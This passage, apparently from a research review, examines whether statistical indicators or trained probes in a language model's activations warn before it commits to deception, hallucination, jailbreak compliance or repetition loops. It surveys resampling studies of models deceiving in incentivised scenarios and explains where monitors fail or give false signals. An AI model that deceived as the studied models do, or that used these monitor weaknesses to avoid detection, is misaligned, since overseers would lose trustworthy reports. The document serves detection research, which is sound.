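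An early warning indicator needs several such estimates to show a trend. Suppose a model's recovery rate halves between the first and second 128 tokens of a response. The lag-1 autocorrelation then rises from 0.9 to 0.95 and the variance nearly doubles. That is a large loss of stability, but the expected change in each indicator is only about as big as its standard error. Random variation could easily hide the change or produce a similar one in a stable response. *A mathematical framework for critical transitions* (2011) shows the same problem in simulations of systems that were approaching a threshold. Autocorrelation rose on average, but one individual run would have led to the wrong prediction.

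If correlations fade slowly, independent information about the average grows more slowly than the length of the response. If Ugail and Howard's exponent of about 0.7 is accurate, doubling the length adds only about 50% more. Combining many channels helps only to the extent that they fluctuate independently, and a shared topic moves many of them together. Researchers can average the indicators at each position over many runs of the same prompt, which could reveal a small but consistent rise before a failure, but a live monitor has only a single response to work with.

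## When does a model become committed to a deceptive or false answer?

Researchers locate critical windows by resampling, which means cutting a response short and having the model write many new endings. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) applied this method to individual tokens in text from GPT-3.5 and found that a single token, sometimes only a space, could change how the rest of the text turned out. Researchers have since used resampling to find the point where a model becomes likely to deceive, which is the point an early warning should come before.

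### Resampling after each sentence

In *The Point of No Return*, Merrill and Srivastava (2026) built five situations that reward deception without instructing the model to deceive. A program has the full facts of each situation, so it can label every answer without human judgement.

| Situation | The model's role | What counts as deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| Bluff | Card player laying cards face down | Claiming a rank that doesn't match the cards |
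| Maze guide | Guide paid for each instruction | Recommending a move that isn't on a shortest path |
| Investment advice | Adviser paid by commission | Recommending the product that pays the most commission and is worst for the investor |
| Car sales | Seller who knows the car's defects | Hiding or playing down a defect |
| Offer negotiation | Job candidate | Claiming a stronger rival offer than the real one |

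These labels are based on the model's behavior, not its intent, so a guide that simply misreads the maze also counts as deceptive.

Merrill and Srivastava tested four reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. They sampled repeatedly from the same starting situation until they had an honest and a deceptive response, and kept one of each. They then cut each response after a given sentence k and sampled 50 continuations. The deception rate at k is

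p(k) = (number of deceptive continuations)/50.

Let p(k) be the fraction of continuations after sentence k that are deceptive. Sentence k is called a commitment point if p(k) is more than 0.3 above p(k − 1). For example, if 10 of 50 continuations are deceptive before a sentence and 32 of 50 are deceptive after it, the rate rises by 0.44, from 0.20 to 0.64, so that sentence is a commitment point.

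Testing every sentence would have taken too much computation, so Merrill and Srivastava searched for a point where the rate exceeded 0.5, then ran eight more rounds, each time dividing the interval with the largest rise. This still took about six weeks on 24 GPUs, so a live monitor couldn't work this way. *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026) likewise treats resampling as a tool for studying a response after it has been generated.

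With 50 continuations, the standard error is about 0.07 for a rate near 0.5 and about 0.10 for the difference between two such rates, so a jump of 0.3 is about three standard errors. If a response's true rate never changed, chance would produce a false jump among its 14 or 15 tested points less than 2% of the time. In a check on 100 responses, 50 continuations recovered 94% of the jumps found with 100 continuations, to within one sentence. That figure is somewhat inflated because the 50 came from the same 100.

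### Where the jumps occur

The last three columns of this table give AUROCs for classifiers tested on recognising a commitment point in a situation they were not trained on.

| Model | Deceptive responses with a jump | Mean position in the reasoning | Activations | Change in activations | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 16.0% | 57.3% | 0.645 | 0.591 | 0.673 |
| R1-Distill Llama-8B | 40.6% | 58.4% | 0.705 | 0.648 | 0.641 |
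| R1-Distill Qwen-14B | 26.1% | 65.7% | 0.653 | 0.617 | 0.707 |
| R1-Distill Qwen-7B | 58.2% | 66.5% | 0.714 | 0.695 | 0.729 |

Many deceptive responses had no commitment point. In offer negotiation, only 2% of Qwen-14B's deceptive responses and 4% of Llama-8B's had a jump, while 82% of Qwen-7B's deceptive maze responses had one. Without a jump, the deception rate may have risen in smaller steps, been high from the start, or stayed fairly low until the model sampled a deceptive answer anyway. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues, 2026) calls the equivalent of this last case on exam questions a "stochastic miss", in which the model gives a wrong answer although the right one was still the most likely.

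Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues also use a different definition of commitment, the point after which one answer's probability stays above a threshold such as 0.8. Across sixteen models and four sets of questions, this point varied widely even within one model and one set, with a standard deviation of about a third of the response's length. The average positions in the table are therefore a poor guide to where a model will commit in any single response.

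A method that takes less computation is to stop the model after each sentence and make it answer immediately. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) did this with maths, science and logic questions in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*. In GPT-OSS-20B, the largest rise in confidence was typically 4.6 times the second largest. They excluded responses in which reasoning raised confidence by less than 0.5, which makes large rises easier to find. The largest rise came after 43–68% of the reasoning in GPT-OSS-20B, but only 13–23% in a Gemma model.

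Forced answers can look settled when further reasoning would still change them. *VERS* (2026) let a model reason until four forced answers in a row agreed. Returning that answer immediately lowered accuracy by 13.7 percentage points compared with letting the model continue. Resampling avoids this problem because the model finishes its reasoning each time. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) sampled four continuations from each of 379 points where a small model had reached a correct maths answer. At 348 of those points, all four continuations kept the answer.

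### Recognising a commitment as it forms

To test whether activations reveal a commitment point, Merrill and Srivastava trained classifiers on four of the situations and tested them on the fifth. The classifiers reached AUROCs of 0.645 to 0.714 using the last layer's activation at the end of a sentence. They reached 0.591 to 0.695 using the change in activation since the previous tested sentence, after compression to fewer dimensions. Compressed activations did better than these compressed changes on three models and equally well on the fourth. This is mild evidence against variance as an indicator, because variance measures how much activations move but not where they are.

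Changes in attention were more informative. Features describing which earlier text the newest token attended to, and how that changed between sentences, gave AUROCs of up to 0.729. Combining attention with compressed activations raised the best AUROC to 0.755. Classifiers based on word counts never exceeded 0.544, so the signal doesn't come from a fixed set of deceptive words.

All these classifiers use the text up to and including the committing sentence, so they detect a commitment as it forms and give no evidence that the activations change beforehand. The committing sentence was also informative to people reading the same text. Merrill and Srivastava showed crowd workers excerpts from responses that ended deceptively. The majority predicted deception in 26% of cases when the excerpt stopped just before the commitment point and in 79% when it included the committing sentence.

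Detecting a commitment could still be useful, because the deceptive message comes later. Based on the average lengths and positions, roughly 15 to 29 sentences of reasoning remain after the first jump. If only the final message can do harm, an alarm at the commitment point would come before the harm, though too late to predict the commitment.

The outcome also isn't fixed at that point, despite the paper's title. Merrill and Srivastava selected at most 8.3% of a model's attention heads and replaced their output with output from an honest continuation. In situations not used to select the heads, this reduced the probability of the committing sentence by 31–77%. In a separate test on Qwen-7B, they pushed the selected heads in an honest direction for the first 50 tokens after the text leading up to a commitment, and the average deception rate fell from 63% to 52%.

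### Outcome variance and variance over time

Resampling gives a variance of its own, which is easy to confuse with the ecologists' indicator. Count each deceptive continuation as 1 and each honest one as 0. If the deception rate is p, the average is p. The average of the squares is also p, because 0 and 1 are their own squares. The variance of the outcome is therefore

p − p² = p(1 − p).

If a response has probability p of ending in deception, the variance of that outcome is p(1 − p). This is 0.09 when p is 0.1, peaks at 0.25 when p is 0.5, and returns to 0.09 when p is 0.9. Outcome variance would therefore rise and then fall during a response whose deception rate climbs gradually from 10% to 90%.

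Outcome variance is measured across many continuations from one point in a response, whereas an ecologist looking for early warnings follows one lake over time. The activations along a single response might barely change while both outcomes are equally likely, or change a lot with each new topic while the outcome is certain. Outcome variance also depends only on the deception rate, p, so it adds no information to that rate and is the same whether a response is heading towards deception or honesty. If p jumps from 0.1 to 0.9 in one sentence, the peak in variance at p = 0.5 never appears.

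Outcome variance falls on average as a model writes a response, because the probability p of an outcome has no predictable trend. This makes p a martingale, a property that *BRIAR* (2026) uses in training reasoning models. Suppose p is 0.1, and the next sentence has a 20% chance of raising it to 0.5 and an 80% chance of lowering it to zero. Outcome variance rises from 0.09 to 0.25 in the first case and drops to zero in the second, for an average of 0.05. The average decrease of 0.04 equals the average squared change in p.

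In this example, every response that ends deceptively first shows a rise in outcome variance, but half the responses that show this rise end honestly. A researcher who collected only deceptive responses would see the rise every time and could mistake it for a perfect warning sign. Boettiger and Hastings found the same selection error in records of collapses.

The martingale property also limits how well any monitor can predict a commitment. If the deception rate is 10%, the chance that it will ever reach 50% is at most 20%, because a higher chance would make the average future rate exceed 10%. A monitor that predicted such a rise every time the rate was 10% would therefore be wrong at least four times out of five, even if it knew the rate exactly.

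Sampling noise can also produce a false signal. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) resampled answers to multiple-choice questions from two models with eight billion parameters. With 20 samples per branch, the estimated probabilities fluctuated throughout the response. With hundreds of samples per branch, the estimates stayed flat or drifted slowly except for sharp changes at a few forks, which roughly matches the critical-window account.

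Bigelow and colleagues show that the noise comes from counting a limited number of outcomes. If each continuation is deceptive with probability p, the deception rate estimated from a simple sample of S continuations has variance p(1 − p)/S. With 50 continuations, that is 0.0018 when p is 0.1 and 0.005 when p is 0.5. The variance of the estimated rate in a sliding window could nearly triple as p rose from 0.1 to 0.5, even if the model had not become less stable.

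### Measuring a preference before the answer is readable

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, measured a model's preference between two answers without sampling. At each token, they calculated the probability that the model would write each answer next. If S(yes) is the logarithm of that probability for "yes", and S(no) is the same for "no", the log-odds are

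δ = S(yes) − S(no).

The model favours "yes" when δ is positive and "no" when it is negative. If we count only these two answers, the probability of "yes" is 1/(1 + exp(−δ)), which is 88% when δ is 2.

In the main task, Qwen3-4B had to say whether the sum of four numbers was even, filling in a five-line template with the verdict on the last line. Zhang and colleagues dated commitment to the first token at which δ favoured the eventual answer by at least 2 and then kept favouring it until a program could read the verdict. On average, commitment came 17 tokens before the verdict was readable on this task, 17 with different answer words, 20 with a reworded prompt, and 31 on a task that compared two sums.

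These leads are less impressive than they look. In the three versions of the even-number task, the median lead was only 9 or 10 tokens. The template's fourth line gives the sum as even or odd, but the program reads only the verdict line, so a person could often work out the verdict several tokens before the program does. In a replication with stricter formatting, the mean leads shrank to between 3.5 and 13.7 tokens.

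A live monitor also couldn't use this definition, because it requires knowing the final answer and that δ won't change sides again. In the main even-number task, δ changed sides an average of 4.3 times per response. Zhang and colleagues tried a live rule that stopped as soon as δ was at least 2 in either direction and had kept the same sign for three tokens. It predicted the final answer only 51–52% of the time in the even-number versions, but 95% of the time in the comparison task. Rules tuned on other responses to the same task did much better, reaching 89–100% accuracy on the stricter templates.

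These changes of side don't contradict the martingale property. δ describes what the model would write if it had to answer before doing the remaining arithmetic, so it isn't the probability of the eventual answer. All these responses also used deterministic decoding, so the eventual answer was fixed from the start.

A linear readout from one layer's activations recovered δ well within each version of the task, with correlations of about 0.93 to 0.96. The correlation fell to 0.44 when the readout was trained on the other versions and applied to the reworded prompt. A readout that tracks commitment under one prompt may therefore track it poorly under another. Because δ settled on wrong answers as well as right ones, it measures which answer the model is about to give, not whether that answer is true or honest.

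### False answers that diverge at the first token

In *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, Akarlar (2026) studied hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. Akarlar sampled 20 completions from Qwen2.5-1.5B for each of 61 prompts. On 27 of the prompts, the model produced at least two correct completions and at least two hallucinated ones.

The correct and hallucinated runs shared the same prompt, so their activations were identical before the first token. For 23 of the 25 prompts analysed, their predictions diverged as soon as the first sampled token entered the text. This is partly because of how the prompts are worded. The first token after "The capital of Myanmar is a city called" already begins either the right name or the wrong one, so no earlier warning in the response could distinguish the two runs.

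Akarlar then tested causation by copying an activation from one run into another, a technique called activation patching. Copying a hallucinated run's activation into a correct run led to a hallucination in up to 87.5% of trials, depending on the layer. The reverse patch produced a correct answer in at most 33.3% of trials, compared with 10.4% when he resampled without patching. He concludes that hallucination is a stable basin that is easy to enter and hard to leave.

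The second comparison gives modest evidence that activations can steer a response back to the truth. The evidence comes from 24 trials at the best of 28 layers, with no correction for testing all 28. The paper also gives several different success rates for patching layer 20 at the first step, from 12.5% to 33.3%.

The 87.5% figure is harder to interpret because it lacks the right control, which would restart the correct runs from the same point without patching and count how many went wrong. If only 10.4% of unpatched runs were correct, up to 89.6% may have hallucinated, so the apparent asymmetry may largely reflect how often this small model hallucinates on these prompts.

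Akarlar also predicted each prompt's hallucination rate from activations before the first token, with a correlation of 0.78. The correlation came mostly from differences between types of prompt, such as arithmetic questions and questions about invented people. Within single types, it was −0.05 for prompts about invented people or things and −0.20 for prompts that contained a false premise. It was 0.45 for factual prompts, but there were only 14 and the result was not statistically significant. Activations at that stage can therefore show that a prompt is risky, but not which of its runs will fail.

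### Was there a hidden choice?

Shkolnikov (2026) argues in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* that a model's later answer does not prove an earlier hidden choice, so we should not assume that a commitment point is the moment when the model secretly decides to deceive. He calls the mistake of inferring such a choice "deferred commitment".

In one experiment, Gemma and Qwen models were given ten numbered options and told to choose one secretly. The transcript then continued with the reply "DONE", and a later question asked which option the model had chosen. The transcript up to that question was identical in every run, so the activations were too, and no run could contain a choice that the others lacked. The models' answers were spread across the ten options. When the prompt instead told the model which option was its secret choice, it assigned that option a probability of about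 99.9%. This suggests that the models can keep a secret choice, but only after the text has specified it.

*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (2026) includes a similar case. After a game, the model wrote that the secret word appeared nowhere in the conversation and that it had been checking guesses against any word that fitted the board. Because this is the model's own account, given after the game, Shkolnikov's controlled experiment is better evidence.

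His argument rules out a choice that differs between runs with identical text, but not a strong preference that all those runs share. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) trained probes to predict whether a reasoning model would use an external tool. The probes were more than 90% accurate before the model had written any reasoning, and altering the activations influenced the decision. If a prompt makes deception 95% likely, the model is in practice committed before it writes anything, and a monitor could raise an alarm immediately.

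The argument also doesn't undermine Merrill and Srivastava's measurements. These compare the continuations of two texts, one with the committing sentence and one without, and don't rely on the model's account of what it had chosen. The jump shows that the sentence made deception more likely, but not that it revealed an existing plan, since the plan may not have existed until the model sampled those words.

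Shkolnikov points out that sampling can select an answer the model ranked lower, so a false answer doesn't necessarily show intent. He asked the models factual questions about an equipment log. When the sampling settings allowed a false answer, about one in five sampled answers was false even when the model preferred the true one. Merrill and Srivastava's deception rate includes both these accidental false answers and the ones the model favoured.

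One way to separate deception from error is to change what the listener knows. In Shkolnikov's simulated case of insider trading, the models' preference for concealment was stronger when the manager didn't already know about the tip, by 33 percentage points for Gemma and 13 for Qwen. These differences fell to 8 points and 1 point, respectively, when he worded the question negatively. Repeating the resampling experiments with an informed listener would show whether a jump in the deception rate depends on there being someone to deceive. A guide that misreads the maze should make the same mistake even if the explorer can see the whole map.

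## Have rising variance, slowing down or flickering been observed before a model goes wrong?

No published study appears to have found that variance or autocorrelation rose in a model's activations before a deceptive act. A direct test would record activations at every token of many responses, calculate these indicators in a sliding window, and compare responses that turned deceptive with responses to the same prompts that stayed honest. The closest studies all differ from this design in important ways, and none involves deception.

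*From drift to snap* samples activations every five turns of a dialogue. Rahman tracks activations from layer to layer while a model reads a jailbreak. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues, 2026) uses activations to measure a model's uncertainty at each token of a prompt. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) tracks output scores while a model responds to jailbreaks. *PsychoPass* (Ozmen and Majumdar, 2026) analyses the text of long attacks on chatbots. *Phase Transitions in Affective Meaning Divergence* (Litchiowong, 2026) looks for critical slowing down in arguments between people.

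| Study | Series runs over | Quantity measured | Sample | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *From drift to snap* | Every fifth turn | Activations | 26 dialogues, one model | Instructions broken or kept |
| Rahman | Layers | Activations at the prompt's last token | 20 prompts, two models | Jailbreaks and ordinary prompts |
| Nikolenko and colleagues | Tokens of the prompt | Uncertainty, from middle-layer activations | Six pairings of prompt sets, three models | Harmful and ordinary requests |
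| Park and colleagues | Tokens of the response | Output scores | 720 responses, four models | Jailbreaks that worked or failed |
| Ozmen and Majumdar | Turns | Text | 7,525 attacks, four models | Attacks that worked or failed |
| Litchiowong | Turns | Text | 652 human conversations | Personal attack or civil throughout |

### Variance

Variance rose in some of these tests and fell in others, but none showed it rising over time in a model's activations before a failure.

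*From drift to snap* looked for a spike in variance before the model broke its instructions and reports none. This is weak evidence against rising variance as a warning sign, because the model typically broke its instructions around turn 10, after only one reading.

The post also reports that activations at turn 5 predicted with 71.4% accuracy whether the model would eventually break its instructions. That figure fits 10 correct predictions out of 14, and in 14 of the dialogues the instruction was never to use contractions. The other 12 dialogues were jailbreak attempts, and the model broke its instructions in all of them. It did so in 21 dialogues in total, so it must have done so in nine of the 14. Always predicting a break would therefore have been right nine times out of 14, one fewer than the activations.

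Variance could instead fall as a model goes wrong. Activations from dialogues in which the model failed formed tight clusters, while those from the five in which it kept complying were scattered. If the same pattern holds over time within a dialogue, variance would fall as the model moved from compliance to failure.

In Rahman's experiment, jailbreaks raised the variance across layers on Qwen2-1.5B but lowered it on Gemma-2B. He suggests that jailbreaks make Qwen's safety training conflict with its training to follow instructions, while Gemma settles early on a refusal. But he recorded only a single pass over each prompt, so the measurements don't show whether either model would have refused. He also proposes halting generation when the variance over recent layers exceeds a threshold, but on Gemma that rule would stop ordinary prompts more readily than jailbreaks.

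The two sets of prompts differ in style and content as well as danger. The ordinary ones include "What is the capital of Bangladesh?", while the jailbreaks use role-play, fictional framing and commands to switch off safety rules. Hoffend (2025) controlled for wording more carefully in a study of how Llama-3.1-70B recognises harmful intent. Hoffend used prompts without obvious trigger words such as "kill" or "steal", and measured how much more each layer's activation changed when a rewording altered the meaning than when it was trivial. A test of variance across layers would need a similar control.

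Nikolenko and colleagues had more prompts and tried about two dozen statistics. They took the activation from a middle layer and multiplied it by the matrix that normally turns the last layer's activation into token scores, a technique called the logit lens. This gives a provisional probability p for every possible next token. The entropy of those probabilities,

H = −Σ p log p,

is low when one token dominates and high when many are plausible. Calculating H at every token of a prompt reduces thousands of series to one.

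They then compared three sets of harmful requests with two sets of ordinary ones. The table gives average AUROCs for a layer about two-thirds of the way through each model.

| Statistic of the entropy series | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of steps in the expected direction | 0.941 | 0.941 | 0.759 |
| Kendall's tau | 0.798 | 0.752 | 0.796 |
| Mean | 0.663 | 0.861 | 0.657 |
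| Standard deviation | 0.638 | 0.939 | 0.585 |
| Lag-1 autocorrelation | 0.560 | 0.579 | 0.542 |

Nikolenko and colleagues conclude that the mean and variance carry little signal. That is fair for Llama and Gemma, but on Qwen the standard deviation did almost exactly as well as the best trend statistic. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (Villani, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) also finds that the distribution of token entropies in hallucinated text carries useful information beyond the average. The spread of entropy can therefore help to classify some prompts and responses, but neither result is an early warning of failure. In Nikolenko and colleagues' experiment, the models only read the prompts, so there was no failure to predict, and the researchers did not check whether any of the requests would have led to a harmful answer.

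Litchiowong tested the theory of critical slowing down most directly, though on people. In Litchiowong's model, two speakers attach increasingly different feelings to the same words, which makes misunderstandings harder to repair. At a saddle-node bifurcation, attempts at repair suddenly collapse. The main data were 652 discussions between Wikipedia editors, of which 389 ended in a personal attack. For the 500 discussions with enough shared vocabulary, Litchiowong used an emotion classifier to estimate the distance between the speakers' feelings about their shared words. Litchiowong then calculated the variance of that distance in a five-turn window and its trend over the last five turns.

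Variance fell in both groups, and faster before an attack. The average Kendall's tau was −0.200 in the discussions that ended in an attack and −0.054 in the civil ones. The difference is statistically significant but small. If the tau values were normally distributed, the difference would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.57.

Litchiowong's explanation is that variance peaks before the collapse and is already dropping by the final turns. If so, windows that end earlier should show the rise. But when Litchiowong moved the window back by one turn, the difference between the groups was no longer significant after correction for multiple tests, and two or three turns back it was far from significant. The variance of toxicity, a score for hostile language, did not distinguish the groups in the final window. Two or three turns earlier, however, it was unusually low in the discussions heading for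 an attack, so an alarm triggered by rising variance would have missed this difference.

No one could have run this measurement live, because the estimate of each speaker's feelings uses everything that person wrote in the discussion, including later turns. In a second set of 1,169 Reddit conversations, the variance of the same measure did not differ significantly between the groups. Litchiowong attributes this to shorter threads and noisier labels, but accepts that the Wikipedia result may not generalise.

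### Autocorrelation

Nikolenko and colleagues may have published the only test of lag-1 autocorrelation on a series derived from activations, and the result is close to chance. The AUROCs of 0.542 to 0.579 in the table are also slightly inflated. Every AUROC in the paper's full list of results is above 0.5, including one for Kendall's tau that the main results give as 0.458. The list therefore seems to count separation between the groups in either direction, so even a useless statistic would score a little above 0.5. The list also doesn't show whether autocorrelation was higher or lower for harmful prompts, and theory predicts that it is higher near a shift.

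Autocorrelation did better at some other depths, reaching 0.757 about halfway through Llama and 0.843 at the first layer recorded in Gemma. These are the best of 24 combinations of model and layer, and no layer did well on all three models. At its first layer, a model has done little more than look up the words, so Gemma's high score there probably reflects how people phrase harmful requests.

The positive evidence comes from human conversations. Litchiowong measured how much the vocabulary of each turn differed from that of the previous turn. The autocorrelation of this measure tended to rise before a personal attack (average tau +0.081) and fall in civil discussions (average tau −0.061), as critical slowing down predicts. Slowing down should also raise variance, but the variance fell, and it fell faster before an attack. Each autocorrelation estimate also came from a five-turn window, which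 contains only four pairs of neighbouring turns.

Litchiowong also tried to predict attacks from the first 60% of each discussion. A classifier using toxicity, sentiment and vocabulary had an AUROC of 0.552. Adding the trend in the autocorrelation of sentiment raised it to 0.618, and no combination did better than 0.628. Litchiowong considers these results too weak to forecast how any single conversation will end. Still, the improvement is the best sign in these studies that a classical indicator contains some advance information, and the test would be worth repeating on conversations with a language model.

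### Slowing down and flickering

None of these studies tested directly for slowing down before a failure, which would require disturbing a model partway through a response and timing its recovery. Such a test should track several recent activations together, because Jaca and colleagues found that distances between single activations were often noisy and poorly related to differences in meaning.

For flickering, one would want to see a model switch repeatedly between, say, refusing and complying before it settled on one of them. Park and colleagues recorded a series in which such switches would be visible. At each token they compared the scores of tokens from compliant phrases, such as "Sure" and "Here's", with those of tokens from refusals, such as "I can't". Their margin is

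S = (average compliance score) − (average refusal score),

where each average covers the ten highest-scoring tokens on its list. The model leans towards complying when S is positive and towards refusing when it is negative.

Park and colleagues counted a reversal when S was positive at the end of the prompt but negative on average during the response. This happened in 40.0% of the jailbreaks that failed and 7.7% of those that worked, so a reversal was usually a return to safety. Flickering would involve repeated crossings, and they did not report how often S crossed zero in each response. Anyone with their data could count the crossings and check whether they become more frequent before the model settles.

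A fit with several regimes shows only that a series has more than one mode, though such fits are sometimes taken as signs of flickering. Carson and Reisizadeh used a switching model partly because neither a single Gaussian nor a single Laplace distribution matched the random part of the changes from sentence to sentence. Their model's switching probabilities are constant, so it can't represent switching that speeds up as a failure approaches.

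*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) applies a similar fit to hallucination, using probabilities instead of activations. It compares the model's log-probability for each token with that of a reference called the oracle. Three regimes fitted better than two in at least 99.9% of the series. The gap between the two log-probabilities varied most in the regime where the model's most exceeded the oracle's. On Qwen3-0.6B, 42% of unsupported tokens fell in this regime, compared with 25% of supported ones.

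This links high variance to hallucinations as they happen. A separate fit in the same paper comes closer to a warning. It identifies a confident but "precarious" regime. After an unsupported claim, this regime took up more of the text before the next claim when that claim was also unsupported. The regime may therefore help to predict further errors, but this comparison doesn't show that it precedes the first error.

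Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *I May Not Have Articulated Myself Clearly*, use a measure that should pick up flickering if it occurs. At each step, they combine the entropy of the token probabilities with how much those probabilities have changed since the previous step, and they score a response by its peak value. Responses with higher peaks were more often wrong on the question sets GSM8K and HotpotQA. However, a single abrupt change produces a peak just as repeated switching does, and the peak may come after the mistake.

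Pendyala claims in *Temporal Instability Phases Precede Reasoning Failure in Generative Models* that a phase of instability comes before failures. The claim is based on scores for qualities of the model's responses, such as factual grounding and awareness of risk, so it concerns text the model has already produced. That instability inside the model comes first is a separate hypothesis. It would be weakened if output often deteriorated with no earlier change in the activations, or if intervening when the activations became unstable did nothing to prevent failures.

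### Position and direction

Statistics that describe a model's state or its direction of change have done better than those that describe how much it fluctuates. In Nikolenko and colleagues' results, the strongest statistic on Llama and Qwen was the share of steps on which entropy moved in the expected direction. Kendall's tau was weaker on those two models but more consistent across all three. Ecologists apply Kendall's tau to a series of variances, but Nikolenko and colleagues apply it to the entropy itself. A high value therefore means that uncertainty rose or fell steadily along the prompt, which doesn't imply a loss of stability.

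Entropy tended to fall over the course of harmful prompts on Llama and Qwen but to rise on Gemma, so Nikolenko and colleagues had to learn the expected direction for each model from other examples. The trend may also reflect phrasing more than danger. When they replaced the ordinary requests with harmless ones that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about disposing of hazardous medical waste, the AUROC of the best statistic fell from 0.941 to about 0.35 on Llama and Qwen. A value below 0.5 means the statistic usually ranked the lookalikes as more harmful than the harmful requests. The researchers leave a comparison with simpler cues, such as a prompt's length and topic, to future work.

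Park and colleagues' margin, S, comes closer to a usable warning because they measured it while the model was responding. When a jailbreak failed, S usually fell below zero early in the response, meaning it favoured refusal. For one question put to Mistral, S first fell below zero at token 5 in an attack that failed and at token 42 in one that worked. Across all 720 responses, the time at which S first fell below zero predicted jailbreak success with an AUROC of 0.784. The average of S over the first five tokens was nearly as predictive, with an AUROC of 0.771.

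Pooling the responses inflates these figures. The success rate ranged from 5% to 80% across the 12 combinations of model and attack, so a score can do well partly by reflecting which combination a response came from. Within a combination, the crossing time had an average AUROC of 0.679, slightly below the 0.702 of a simple keyword check for refusals. All the responses also used deterministic decoding, so the first few tokens only revealed an outcome that was already fixed once the last prompt was in place.

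Acting on the margin can still prevent harm. Park and colleagues tried a rule that replaces the response with a standard refusal if S has not favoured refusal within five tokens. The rule cut the overall success rate of the jailbreaks from 39.6% to 13.1%, but made no difference to attacks that built up over several turns, on any of the four models. It never halted a plain harmless question, which is hard to explain from the rule alone, since a model answering helpfully has little reason to favour refusal tokens. It did halt 46% of harmless requests that Park and colleagues put into the format of a jailbreak.

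Park and colleagues also compared the margin with activations, measuring how far each activation pointed in a direction associated with refusal. The two agreed in 10 of the 12 combinations. On Llama, where the match was closest, the output scores typically moved one token before the activations did. They think this is because each new token feeds back into the next activation. Activations therefore don't necessarily give an earlier warning than the output, though the comparison used a layer halfway through the network, and other layers might respond sooner.

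*TrajGuard* (2026) applies the same idea to activations throughout a response. It averages the activations for harmless instructions and for malicious ones to get a centre for each, then tracks how far the current state has drifted towards the malicious region as the model writes. Like Johnson and Huo's formula, this measures distance from a boundary and needs labelled examples to locate the boundary.

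Comparisons of this kind can mislead if one group of responses is longer than the other, as Ozmen and Majumdar show. They had one model try to talk four target models, including a copy of itself, into giving harmful answers within eight turns. They represented each message as a vector, so each conversation formed a path. Classifiers given the shape of that path distinguished successful attacks from failed ones with an AUROC of 0.991. Nearly all of that performance came from conversation length, because failed attacks always ran for the full eight turns, while successful ones ended after 3.3 on average. Removing the number of turns from the classifiers' inputs made no difference, because the path also gets longer with every turn.

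To remove this advantage, Ozmen and Majumdar kept only the 2,926 conversations with at least six turns and cut each to its first six. The AUROC dropped to between 0.65 and 0.70. Variance and autocorrelation calculated on activations can have the same error, because the autocorrelation of activations changes with position even in harmless text.

After the correction, the signal was weak but appeared early. Given only the first two turns, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.61. The successful attacks in this group all succeeded at turn 6 or later, so the signal was present at least four turns beforehand. Llama Guard, a safety classifier that looks for harmful content, did no better than chance even with the first four turns. The most important features included long runs of falling values and the timing of outliers. However, every conversation in the data was an attack, so the classifier predicts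 which attacks will work but hasn't been tested on telling attacks from ordinary chats. The test also relied on knowing that a conversation would last until turn 6, which a live monitor couldn't know at turn 2.

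## Do trained probes warn earlier than statistical indicators?

Trained probes have warned of one kind of failure before it began, the repetition loop, in which a model repeats the same text until it reaches its length limit. No published study appears to have shown that the variance or autocorrelation of activations can do the same, or to have compared those indicators directly with a probe. The best evidence on probes comes from De Negri and colleagues, who trained them to raise an alarm before a loop and compared them with simpler scores.

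### Training a probe to fire early

A linear probe multiplies each number in an activation h by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1/(1 + exp(−(w · h + b))).

Training sets the weights w and the constant b so that tokens labelled positive get high scores and the rest get low ones. If the positive tokens are those inside a loop, the probe learns to recognise loops. De Negri and colleagues started the positive labels 256 tokens before the loop's onset, so that the probe would also learn what comes before a loop. On Apertus-8B, the first alarm then came before the onset in 66% of detected loops, compared with 54% when the labels started at the onset.

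They also took the training tokens from a 512-token window centred on the onset of the loop. A loop can run for thousands of tokens, so without the window most of the positive examples would come from long after the onset, when the loop is easy to recognise.

They trained two versions of the probe. A frozen probe reads the model's activations as they are, which takes almost no extra compute. An adapted probe also learns small changes to the layers below it that make the activations easier to read. The model that generates the text has to stay unchanged, so an adapted probe needs a second pass through those layers.

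AUROC over whole responses can't show whether this training worked, because it ignores timing. De Negri and colleagues demonstrated this by altering the scores of an adapted probe whose first alarm came before the onset in 43% of detected loops. When they kept only the highest score in each response and set the others to the minimum, the AUROC stayed the same but that share fell to 2%. When they instead shuffled the scores within each response, the AUROC again stayed the same but the share rose to 96%.

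Choosing a probe by AUROC is risky. The frozen probe had an AUROC above 0.96 at every layer of Apertus, but at the best layer it flagged seven times as many of the last 256 tokens before the onset as at the worst.

### Warnings of repetition loops

De Negri and colleagues gave 3,630 prompts to Apertus-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B and sampled ten responses to each prompt, with a limit of 4,096 tokens per response. The AI model Claude marked where each loop began, and people checked every test response that had reached the limit. Between 3% and 9% of the main test responses contained loops. The researchers set each threshold so that at most 5% of harmless validation responses raised an alarm.

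The table gives the share of detected loops in which the first alarm came before onset. Random alarms flag each token with the same small probability.

| Monitor | Apertus-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random alarms | 25% | 34% | 17% |
| Best untrained score | 30% | 36% | 20% |
| Frozen probe | 66% | 59% | 26% |
| Adapted probe | 72% | 58% | 39% |
| Random alarms, new prompt sources | 22% | 14% | 20% |
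| Frozen probe, new prompt sources | 46% | 20% | 12% |
| Adapted probe, new prompt sources | 100% | 53% | 73% |

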